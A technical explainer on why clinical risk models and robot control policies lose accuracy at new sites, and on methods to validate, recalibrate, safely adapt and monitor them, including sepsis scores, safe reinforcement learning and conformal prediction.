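A model's AUROC can fall at a new site even if its predicted risks are correct. Suppose half of the patients at one hospital have a 2% risk and half have a 20% risk, and a model assigns every patient the correct risk. Its AUROC is 0.73. At a second hospital, half have an 8% risk and half have a 14% risk, and the model is again correct for every patient. The average risk is 11% at both hospitals, but the AUROC at the second is only 0.58 because the patients' risks are closer together.

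This effect can be large. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external validation. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the external patients being more uniform, and the rest had other causes.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate the two explanations. They predicted deaths within 30 days of a heart-valve replacement at the five Dutch hospitals with the most patients. They trained each model on four of the hospitals and tested it on the fifth. Four of the five models performed worse at the test hospital than in internal validation. They then gave more weight to test patients who resembled the training patients.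 The gap shrank or disappeared at three hospitals, which suggests that a different mix of patients had caused most of it. The gap remained at Hospital 5, so the model tested there may have a fault that internal validation missed.

The evidence about Hospital 5 is limited because only about 45 of its patients died. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases, and none of the five hospitals had 100 deaths.

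Brier scores are also hard to compare between groups with different death rates. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used this score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. A model that gives every patient the group's average risk scores 0.027 where 2.8% die and 0.037 where 3.9% die. Lower scores are better, so the group with the higher death rate can appear to have worse predictions even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

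An explanation based on the mix of patients matters most to the source hospital, which can keep using the model on its own patients, but the target hospital still has to treat the patients it has. At all five hospitals, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found markedly larger errors for patients unlike those in the training data, and at three of them such patients were a substantial share of the total.

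### Good results caused by similar patients

A model can also pass a test because the new patients happen to resemble those it was trained on. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, then tested them at the others. They measured calibration as the average difference between predicted and observed risk.

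For patients who had surgery without chemotherapy, models trained at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore had an average error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama. In Graz, Austria, the error was nearly 0.35. A team that tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have successfully validated the models on two continents without learning that they failed in Graz.

After five years, 22% of patients in Baltimore were alive without a recurrence, compared with 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. Differences in overall recurrence mattered more than geographic distance, and the 40-percentage-point difference between Baltimore and Graz is large enough to explain an error of 0.35.

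Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose among published models by comparing its own overall outcome rate with the rate where each model was built. This is easy to do and worked well in their data, but it mainly helps keep the average prediction accurate. A model from Graz was well calibrated for similar low-risk patients in Cleveland, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%, and using it to decide whom to treat was hardly better than treating everybody.

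### External or local validation

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In one of their examples, a model that predicts death from COVID-19 was tested on 24 groups of patients. At a new site, the number of deaths could plausibly be anything from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A passing result can also become out of date. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when it predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the observed rate was 4.1%. By 2011 the predicted rate was 7.6% and the observed rate was 2.8%, although the model still ranked patients about as well as before.

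Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation, at many sites and over time, followed by a local study before a hospital uses the model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, would instead have each hospital test the model on its own records, run it silently, tune it and then repeat the test regularly. They argue that researchers choose external data sets for their availability rather than for how well they represent the hospitals that will use the model, and that many models rely on how a hospital operates. They would therefore question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

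Their argument is strongest when a hospital is deciding whether to switch a model on. A study at another hospital could not have produced the four thresholds for Epic's version 2. But a local test comes late, after the hospital has chosen a product and connected it to its records, and the next hospital can't tell from the results what to expect. *From bedside to bench* maintains that external validation is essential for any tool meant to be used outside the place that built it, though it agrees that no tool is ever fully validated.

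Local validation is also hard to do at scale. If each of the 731 hospitals that had version 2 in 2025 needed 100 sepsis cases for a test, one round would require about 73,000 cases, ten times the number in Wong and colleagues' study. Software can count alerts, but someone has to decide which patients truly had sepsis, and automatic labels do not always match doctors' reviews of the records.

A small hospital may have too few cases to test a model well. If it admits 2,000 patients a year and 2% develop sepsis, it sees 40 cases a year. If the model catches 24 of them, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. Collecting 100 cases would take two and a half years, by which time the patients or the model may have changed. Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model. Establishing that the model is safe, however,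 takes more evidence than adapting it.

Small hospitals therefore depend on external validations, especially those that report separate results for many similar hospitals. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the intended use. A model built and used at one hospital may need only temporal and silent testing there before a cautious introduction, while one sold nationwide also needs testing across institutions. Matching tests to use seems more workable than replacing one kind of validation with the other.

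### Clean trials of a robot

Robot tests usually have far smaller samples, because each trial takes time and a failure can damage the machine. SPiDR's policy, for example, completed ten trials on a four-legged robot without a fall. If the true chance of a fall is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

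(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean trials in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten clean trials are therefore compatible with a robot that falls on one walk in four. When the number of clean trials, n, is larger, the limit is close to 3/n, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 trials without a fall. If they plan to allow one fall, they need 473.

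Even a 1% limit on the share of walks that end in a fall is weak protection for a busy robot. A robot that falls on 0.9% of its walks and makes 100 walks a day would fall about six times a week.

### Many trials under few conditions

The calculation applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose engineers run 299 trials without a failure on a dry laboratory floor, then send the robot to a warehouse where a tenth of its walks cross wet concrete. The trials give an upper bound of 1% for the failure rate on dry floors but no bound for wet ones. If the robot fell on every wet walk, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. More trials on the dry floor would barely change this figure.

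The engineers could instead divide the 299 trials among the warehouse's floor types in proportion to how much of each there is. If the robot completed every trial without a fall, the upper limit on its overall fall rate would be 1%, but only about 30 of the trials would be on wet concrete, where the limit would be 9.5%. Testing only one robot leaves a similar gap, since a worn joint or a badly fitted sensor on the next robot may cause falls that the first never had.

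Hospital studies have many more cases but can test a model under just as few conditions. At MetroHealth, Wong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was only 0.92 to 0.93, because the hospital contributed 103,818 encounters. Across the four health systems, however, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. For a manager at a fifth system, the study is closer to a sample of four than to a sample of 227,091. If all five systems were random draws from the same population, the fifth result would have a 40% chance of falling outside the range of the other four.

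## Adapting a model after it arrives

A hospital whose sepsis score overstates every patient's risk can adjust the score instead of replacing it. The table lists the usual adjustments, from smallest to largest.

| Change | What the local data must supply | Effect on the ranking of patients |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The score at which an alert goes out | None |
| New intercept | One shift that applies to every risk | None |
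| New intercept and slope | A shift and a stretch | None, if the slope is positive |
| Refitted coefficients | A new weight for each input | Can change it |
| Fine-tuning | Corrections to a model's existing weights | Can change it |
| Retraining from scratch | Every weight | Can change it |

Larger changes to a model can correct more kinds of error, but they need more local cases. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, of whom 40 (2%) developed sepsis. The true rate is plausibly between 1.5% and 2.7%, which is precise enough to set a rough intercept. If the hospital refitted a model with 20 inputs on the same records, it would have only two sepsis cases per weight, and the new weights would largely reflect chance. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison by Ewout Steyerberg and others, who preferred modest updates, such as a new intercept, to re-estimating every weight.

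### Recalibrating predicted risks

A new threshold changes who sets off an alert but not the risk that a doctor quotes to a patient. Recalibration corrects the risks themselves, usually with the equation

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p),

where p is the original risk, p′ is the corrected one and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds. The intercept a shifts every prediction, and the slope b stretches or compresses them. With a = 0 and b = 1, nothing changes.

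Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk for every patient in a group, but only 2% have the event. The log-odds are −3.18 for 4% and −3.89 for 2%, so with b fixed at 1, a is −0.71. This shift multiplies every patient's odds by about 0.49. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.12, which is a risk of about 11%. A 90% risk falls only to 82%, so the correction does not halve every risk. If the predicted risks vary within the group, the right shift is slightly different, and software finds it by fitting.

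The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 0.5, a 10% risk becomes 25% and a 90% risk becomes 75%. Changing the intercept alone cannot do this. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that still understated low risks and overstated high ones after researchers had refitted the intercept. The models came from a younger population, in which body weight and cholesterol were associated differently with dementia.

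Recalibration does not change how a model ranks patients, because adding a constant to the log-odds, or multiplying them by a positive number, preserves their order. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and a model that ranks patients wrongly will still do so even if its average prediction is now correct.

The Dutch intensive-care model trained on pooled records had this problem, because it overestimated risk about threefold for heart-surgery patients but not for others. A single new intercept would improve predictions for heart-surgery patients but worsen them for everyone else. A separate intercept for heart-surgery patients is equivalent to adding a heart-surgery coefficient to the model, so it can improve the ranking of patients. It would lower a heart-surgery patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 3%, below that of a patient outside the group at 8%.

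### Transfer learning in hospitals

In transfer learning, developers train a model on source data and then continue training it on data from the target. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, moved two models, a set of boosted decision trees and a six-layer neural network, from a Boston hospital's intensive-care records to Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. They had usable records for 6,891 patients from Boston but only 453 from Shanghai, of whom 144 had sepsis. The researchers froze the neural network's first three layers, trained the other three on the Shanghai records, and then fine-tuned the whole network.

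On Boston patients, the models predicted sepsis four hours ahead with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.96. The table gives the results for Shanghai patients.

| Training data | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Shanghai only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Boston, then Shanghai | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the local data. Starting from the Boston model added only 0.01, too little to distinguish from chance with so few patients. Chen and colleagues report that transfer also helped when they trained on smaller samples of the Shanghai records, as a hospital with few cases of its own would have to do.

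The network still needed a new threshold after fine-tuning. At the default threshold of 0.5, the transferred network classified 78% of cases correctly, compared with 84% for the locally trained one, even though the transferred network had a slightly higher AUROC. The researchers later ran a combination of the two models live on 67 patients and measured AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. But for patients with sepsis, they evaluated only predictions made close to onset, and the comparison patients never had sepsis during their stay. This made the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in continuous use.

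In 2021, Gabriel Wardi and colleagues studied a larger transfer, using a model that predicts septic shock, the stage of sepsis in which blood pressure fails. They reported that, with transfer learning, the model performed about as well at a second hospital as at the first. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, describe this as a retrospective study of about 180,000 emergency department patients in California and Georgia. They rated the study's risk of bias as unclear for both the choice of predictors and the analysis.

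Retraining was less successful in a German study of children with suspected appendicitis. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) trained models on 430 children in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. They then retrained the models on all the Regensburg children and 80% of the Düsseldorf children, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table gives AUROCs for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

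| Prediction | Regensburg | Düsseldorf, original model | Düsseldorf, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Complicated appendicitis | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The retrained model's test set had only about 60 children, so the study cannot show whether retraining helped a little or not at all. Missing measurements, which retraining cannot recover, may explain why the original performance did not return. Ultrasound showed the appendix in 65% of the Regensburg children but only 24% of the Düsseldorf ones, and the Düsseldorf records had no information on blood flow in the appendix.

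Surgeons operated on 38% of the children in Regensburg and 81% in Düsseldorf. A model trained to predict surgery learns the hospital's policy as well as the children's condition, and retraining it in Düsseldorf teaches it Düsseldorf's policy. A higher AUROC after retraining would not show that more of the right children had surgery.

### The case against automatic recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues use the term "reflexive recalibration" to describe researchers adjusting a miscalibrated model without asking why it is wrong. In their hypothetical example, Hospital A builds a model, X, to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. X is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Hospital B notices the miscalibration and recalibrates X to produce a new model, X\*. Whether X or X\* is better depends on facts that Hospital B did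 not consider when it recalibrated.

| How pathologists work | Better model |
|---|---|
| A's approach is typical and B's is unusual | X in most places |
| B's approach is typical and A's is unusual | X\* in most places |
| Both approaches are common | X or X\*, depending on the hospital's approach |
| Three different approaches are common | X, X\* or a third model, depending on the approach |
| A's approach is typical and B is about to adopt it | X, even at Hospital B |

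According to Swaminathan and colleagues, switching to X\* automatically would probably cause harm in the first and last situations and give worse results than necessary in the third and fourth.

Knowing the cause of a difference between sites can also save other hospitals from collecting data. One prostate cancer model was developed from a screening trial that recorded every participant's family history, including mild cases in distant relatives. Ordinary clinics tend to record only striking histories, such as a father who died of the disease, so a recorded family history predicts cancer more strongly in clinic data than in trial data. Even a clinic with few patients can use this finding to choose between models. By contrast, validating a model separately at each of the roughly 5,000 American hospitals with an intensive-care unit would be prohibitively expensive, and many of those units have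 fewer than five beds.

### The case for updating

A hospital can measure how often an outcome occurs now, but often cannot find out why the rate differs from the model's prediction. EuroSCORE came to overestimate deaths after heart surgery, which could be because surgery improved or because the mix of patients changed, and researchers might need years to separate the two explanations. Meanwhile, hospitals would be giving patients a risk estimate almost three times too high, and some patients might refuse an operation that would help them. Since the model still ranked patients about as well as before, a hospital could correct much of the error immediately by updating the model's intercept.

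The five situations also favour local updating more than they first appear to. In the first four, X\* suits Hospital B's own patients because B's pathologists still work as they did when the hospital collected its data. The harm in the first situation comes from using X\* elsewhere. Hospital B harms its own patients only in the last situation, and it could avoid this by asking its pathologists whether they plan to change their methods. The argument is therefore stronger against publishing a recalibrated model for general use than against using one locally.

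Recalibration is more dangerous when the local outcome data are wrong. If a hospital's definition of sepsis misses half of the cases, recalibration will roughly halve patients' predicted risks even though they are as ill as before. Staff can check for this error by reading a sample of patient records. Outcome data can also be misleading once staff act on the model's scores, because treatment may prevent some of the predicted events.

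Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a hospital may lack the expertise and data to find causes, and they do not oppose recalibration after even a partial investigation. A hospital that has checked its outcome definition and knows of no upcoming change in practice has good reason to recalibrate for its own use while it keeps looking for the cause.

### Learning on a real robot

A hospital can refit a risk score on stored records without affecting any patient, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions in the real world, and some of them may damage it or hurt someone. Safe adaptation methods limit either how far the robot's policy can change or what the robot may do while it learns.

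The smallest change is to choose among ready-made policies. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses a simulator to build a large collection of policies, each suited to a different goal and as safe as possible under a range of conditions. On the real robot, a statistical model learns how each policy's real safety score differs from its simulated one. This resembles recalibration because it corrects the simulator's predictions without altering the policies. The robot tries a policy only if its predicted safety, minus a margin for uncertainty, meets the limit. For example, a hockey puck might have to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. If the predicted distance is 20 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, a margin of two standard deviations gives a cautious estimate of 12 cm, so the robot may try the shot.

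Kaushik and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that hit a real puck. The robot never broke the limit in eight runs of 15 shots each. It broke the limit an average of 4.4 times per run without the learned correction, and 3.0 times per run with a collection built for only one level of friction. If the 120 shots were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5% per shot.

### Small corrections to a walking policy

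Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, let a four-legged robot change its policy, but only slightly. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W₀. SLowRL freezes W₀ and computes

W₀x + BAx,

where B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ordinary fine-tuning would adjust 65,536 weights, while this method adjusts 512. A safety filter also monitors the robot's tilt. If a fall seems likely, it gives control to a recovery policy that returns the robot to a stable stance. The engineers defined the safe region by hand because boundaries learned in simulation did not match the real robot.

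The only hardware result is for jumping on flat ground. In 60 minutes, the average reward rose from −19 to −7, while ordinary fine-tuning with the same safety filter levelled off near −15. The paper's headline saving of 46.5% in training time comes from moving a policy between two simulators. The paper also gives conflicting failure counts for jumping, with an average of 2.0 per run in a table but zero in the text. The table lists 17.5 for ordinary fine-tuning with the filter. It is unclear whether these counts come from the real robot.

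In the simulator tests, the robot also had to update its critic, here a network that predicts future reward. When the critic stayed frozen, its predictions still reflected the first simulator, and the policy failed to learn a good gait. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) addresses a similar problem by keeping earlier experience in the training data and delaying changes to the policy, which gives the critic time to adjust to the real robot. This remedy was tested in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car.

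### Adapting without forgetting

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, allow every weight to change but make some changes expensive. They add to the training loss a penalty of

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ⁰ is a weight's value after training in simulation and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ measures how strongly that weight affected the policy's actions across the randomized simulators. The robot can therefore adjust less important weights to suit its present task while keeping most of what it learned about other conditions. The training also includes a safety cost, with a stricter limit than in simulation.

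On a real robot arm that had to reach a target and hold still, policies that adapted for reward alone learned to move faster, overshot the target, hit the joint limits and did not recover. Policies that also accounted for the safety cost stayed within the limits on average. In a harder task, the arm practised grasping a box at one position for 100 attempts. Its success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the average safety cost fell to zero. These figures come from five training runs, so the increase may be from one success in five to three.

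These methods still learn partly from violations on the real machine. In the grasping task, software stopped the arm 10 degrees before its mechanical limits, so violations did little harm, but a robot on a staircase has no such margin. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that real conditions stay within the range covered in simulation, and the robot cannot detect when they fall outside it.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

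Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, allow a robot to learn freely until doing so might exceed its cost budget. Their method, SOOPER, needs a cautious policy that is already safe on the real robot, for example one trained in simulation with a penalty for uncertainty. Before each action, the robot checks whether

cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. If the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2 and the discounted estimate is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the robot can take the action. If the estimate is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the cautious policy takes over.

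The estimate includes a penalty where the robot's learned model of its own dynamics is uncertain. As the robot collects real data, the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the cautious policy has to intervene less often. Between real trials, the new policy trains in the learned model. Each simulated episode ends if the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy then receives only the reward that the cautious policy would be expected to earn. The new policy therefore learns to avoid interventions when it can safely earn more reward.

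Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also show that the regret, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks. The proof assumes known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty, and a cautious policy that is safe.

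SOOPER's hardware test used a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a policy trained in a simulator. Across five runs, its average reward roughly doubled during learning, and its average cost met the constraint throughout. This is the best hardware evidence among these methods that a robot can improve substantially while meeting a cost constraint, although it comes from one small vehicle on one task.

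### Testing an update before using it

Engineers can also avoid exploration on the real robot entirely. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a method called Dejavu, in which a safe policy keeps running while engineers train its replacement in a simulator. Engineers estimate the replacement's cost from the running policy's real data, using the importance weighting found in off-policy evaluation. The replacement takes over only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit.

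The test works like a series of bets that the replacement is safe. It starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after each run of the current policy:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y)).

Y is the weighted cost of that run, m is the cost limit on the same scale, and λ is the stake. The capital grows when the cost is below the limit and shrinks when it is above. If the replacement's true expected cost is above the limit, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Engineers can therefore check the capital after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α, without weakening the guarantee.

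A robot may receive many updates, and the risks of error add up. If engineers tested 20 unsafe replacements independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%. Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed lifetime risk among all future tests. In the simplest version, half goes to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. With a lifetime risk of 7.5%, the first test needs a capital of about 27 and the second needs 80. Dejavu also passes the share of a successful test on to later tests, so they do not have to be as strict. In the experiments, a further 2.5% covered the chance that the starting policy was unsafe, bringing the total to 10%.

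A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but its policies will more often fail the test or need more data to pass. When random variation is the main obstacle, halving the gap between a policy's expected cost and the limit roughly quadruples the data required. The replacement must also act much like the current policy, or the importance weights become extreme. The method caps these weights, and the test can underestimate the cost if the cap takes effect.

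Dejavu stayed within its guarantee on three simulated tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that remained safe. No one has reported a test on hardware, where the data requirement could be a serious obstacle. Two of the tasks allowed 10 million steps in the environment that stood in for reality. A car that acts 60 times a second would need 46 hours of driving to collect that many. The guarantee also assumes that the real dynamics never change, so it does not cover a robot whose joints wear out.

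Other guarantees depend on how well the robot can identify its new environment. Han and Feng prove that their adaptive policy's cost is at most d + Lε, where ε is the average error in its estimate of the environment and L is the sensitivity of cost to that error. More real samples reduce ε, so the bound is weakest on arrival, when the robot has few samples. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains on a range of tasks and guarantees safety while the policy adapts to a new one. Its experiments use only grid worlds, and it leaves distribution shift to future work.

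### Updating a medical device

Regulators also ask developers to decide, before making an update, how they will test it. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a cleared device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

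The guidance calls for three documents. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make and states whether they will apply to every device or differ between sites. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set acceptance criteria and deliver the update to users. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

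A plan for a sepsis score might allow a new intercept and threshold at each hospital. It could require at least 100 local cases, a separate set of patients for testing, and a minimum sensitivity fixed before anyone sees the results. If the updated model fell below that minimum, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to turn the score into a tool that recommends antibiotics, because the device has to keep its intended use.

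Such a plan prevents a manufacturer from choosing a favourable test after the fact, but it doesn't ensure that an update suits future patients. Hospital B's recalibrated cancer model could pass every test on last year's records and still be wrong as soon as the pathologists changed their methods. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by requiring in the protocol that someone ask each hospital about planned changes in practice before recalibrating its model.

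## Detecting that a model no longer applies

An update can help only if someone notices that the model needs one. Between updates, a robot or a hospital also needs to recognise individual cases that the model cannot handle. Researchers call inputs unlike a model's training data out-of-distribution, and build detectors for them. When a detector flags an input, the system can abstain, withholding its output and leaving the decision to a person or a simpler system.

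### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and changed sites

An engineer may want to know whether an input is unusual, whether the model is wrong about it, or whether the site as a whole has changed. None of these conditions implies another, as three invented cases of a sepsis score show.

| Case | Unusual input? | Model wrong? | Site changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 104-year-old arrives with a broken wrist, and the model correctly gives a low risk | Yes | No | No |
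| Steroid tablets suppress a patient's fever, the readings look ordinary, and the model misses the sepsis | No | Yes | No |
| A new geriatric ward doubles the share of patients over 80, whom the model scores as accurately as before | No | No | Yes |

An out-of-distribution detector addresses only the first column. It measures how far an input is from the training data, or how much several models disagree about it, and flags the input if that measurement exceeds a threshold. If engineers set the threshold so that 1% of source inputs exceed it, the detector will flag about 1% of inputs even at a site where nothing has changed.

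An analyst has to compare many records to find out whether a site has changed, but a large comparison will also detect differences that don't matter. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises from 60.0 to 60.5, with a standard deviation of 18 years. In a comparison of 20,000 earlier patients with 20,000 later ones, the rise would be statistically significant, although half a year of age hardly affects anyone's risk.

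### What patient records cannot reveal

A model's errors are the hardest to detect, because a hospital may not learn a patient's outcome for days. Suppose two hospitals have identical distributions of patient records, but sepsis develops in 15% of patients with high lactate at Hospital A and 30% at Hospital B, for reasons the records do not show. A model trained at Hospital A would understate these patients' risk at Hospital B by half.

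Software that monitors only the records receives the same data from both hospitals, so it raises an alarm equally often at both. If it detects the problem at Hospital B 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm at Hospital A 90% of the time. A better algorithm or more records would not help, but checking a few outcomes would. Among 100 high-lactate patients, the hospital would expect about 15 cases if the model still applied and about 30 if it did not, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

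In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues examined which assumptions could take the place of target outcomes. They considered three: the inputs are similar in the two places, some single model of the chosen type is accurate in both, and the risk for any given input is the same (covariate shift). They proved that covariate shift and only one of the other two cannot guarantee an accurate model at the target. A related result shows what the first two achieve together:

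target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

Here, d measures how well models of the chosen type could tell source inputs from target inputs, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single model of that type could achieve. Engineers can estimate d from records alone, but they can't estimate λ that way. Between Hospitals A and B, d is zero, so only λ limits how much worse the model can be at Hospital B.

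The covariate shift assumption is too weak by itself because the target may contain inputs that never occurred at the source. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about control, where even unlimited source data cannot determine the right actions at the target if a demonstrator visits entirely different states in the two environments. An analyst who assumed pure prevalence shift could estimate the number of cases from records, as in the earlier lactate example. Hospital B does not satisfy that assumption, so an analyst who relied on it there would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

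Robots have an advantage here because they observe the next state a fraction of a second after they act and can compare it with the movement they predicted. Falls and collisions are rare, however, and may still come too late to serve as a warning.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a safety margin with a known miss rate. Suppose a model predicts how much clearance a robot will keep from an obstacle, and engineers check it on nine runs that they left out of training. It overestimated the clearance by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 12 cm. The engineers want a margin that is large enough at least 80% of the time. With n errors and a tolerated miss rate α, they take the error in position

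(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

when they sort the errors from smallest to largest. Here that is the eighth, so the margin is 7 cm. If the model predicts a clearance of 20 cm on the next run, the engineers can claim at least 13 cm.

This works for any model, because it depends only on ranks. If the tenth run is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 7 cm only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 20%. For a 95% claim, the engineers would need at least 19 runs.

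The argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten was equally likely. If the tenth run takes place on a new floor that triples the errors, it is no longer exchangeable with the others. Tripling the nine earlier errors gives 3, 6, 6, 9, 12, 12, 15, 21 and 36 cm, and a margin of 7 cm covers only three of these. Nothing in the calculation would reveal this, because it uses only the old errors. Successive steps of one walk are not exchangeable either, since each depends on the one before.

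Even with exchangeable runs, the 80% target is an average over conditions. If four fifths of the runs are dry, a margin that is large enough on 95% of dry runs and only 20% of wet ones still meets it.

### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot's predictions are too unfamiliar to trust. The method, UNISafe, is for robots that work from camera images. A network called a world model compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. Engineers can train a safety filter on these predictions, but errors in the predictions carry over to the filter. In one example, a world model had no training data on a car entering a forbidden region, so it predicted that the car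 would jump from there to a safe place.

UNISafe trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to be similar where training data was plentiful and to differ elsewhere. UNISafe measures this disagreement as u, which excludes randomness that all the networks predict, such as sensor noise. Unlike SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators, this check continues while the robot works.

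Seo and colleagues set the threshold for u using recorded runs left out of training. For a real robot arm, they used 30 runs. They found the value of u that 90% of the steps in each run stayed below, and took the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the threshold ε. A new run from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of keeping 90% of its steps below ε. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because the 30 runs include no unfamiliar situations and the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

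The filter's safety margin for a latent state z is

m(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ(z) is negative in a known type of failure and κ is a positive constant. The margin is therefore negative if the robot has failed or if the prediction is too uncertain. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of a state is the smaller of its margin now and the best value the robot can reach with its next action. A negative value means that every course of action ends in a known failure or an unfamiliar situation. While the robot works, the filter does one of three things:

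- If the proposed action has u of at most ε and leads to a state of sufficiently high value, the robot carries it out.
- If not, a backup policy chooses the action, provided that the backup action has u of at most ε.
- If even the backup action is too uncertain, the robot halts and waits for a person.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter, without the halting rule, on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

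| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with u including random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last version had the fewest failures, but it succeeded less often than the arm with no filter. The threshold also matters. In a simulated driving task whose training data contained no failures, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

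The researchers tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, replaying 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures did. When the researchers changed the colour of a block, the networks' predictions still agreed and the arm kept working, but the arm halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. A detector that used only the images might have stopped the arm in both cases.

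Seo and colleagues caution that the world model can be wrong even on familiar inputs. They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no new kind of disturbance.

### When a stricter filter is not safer

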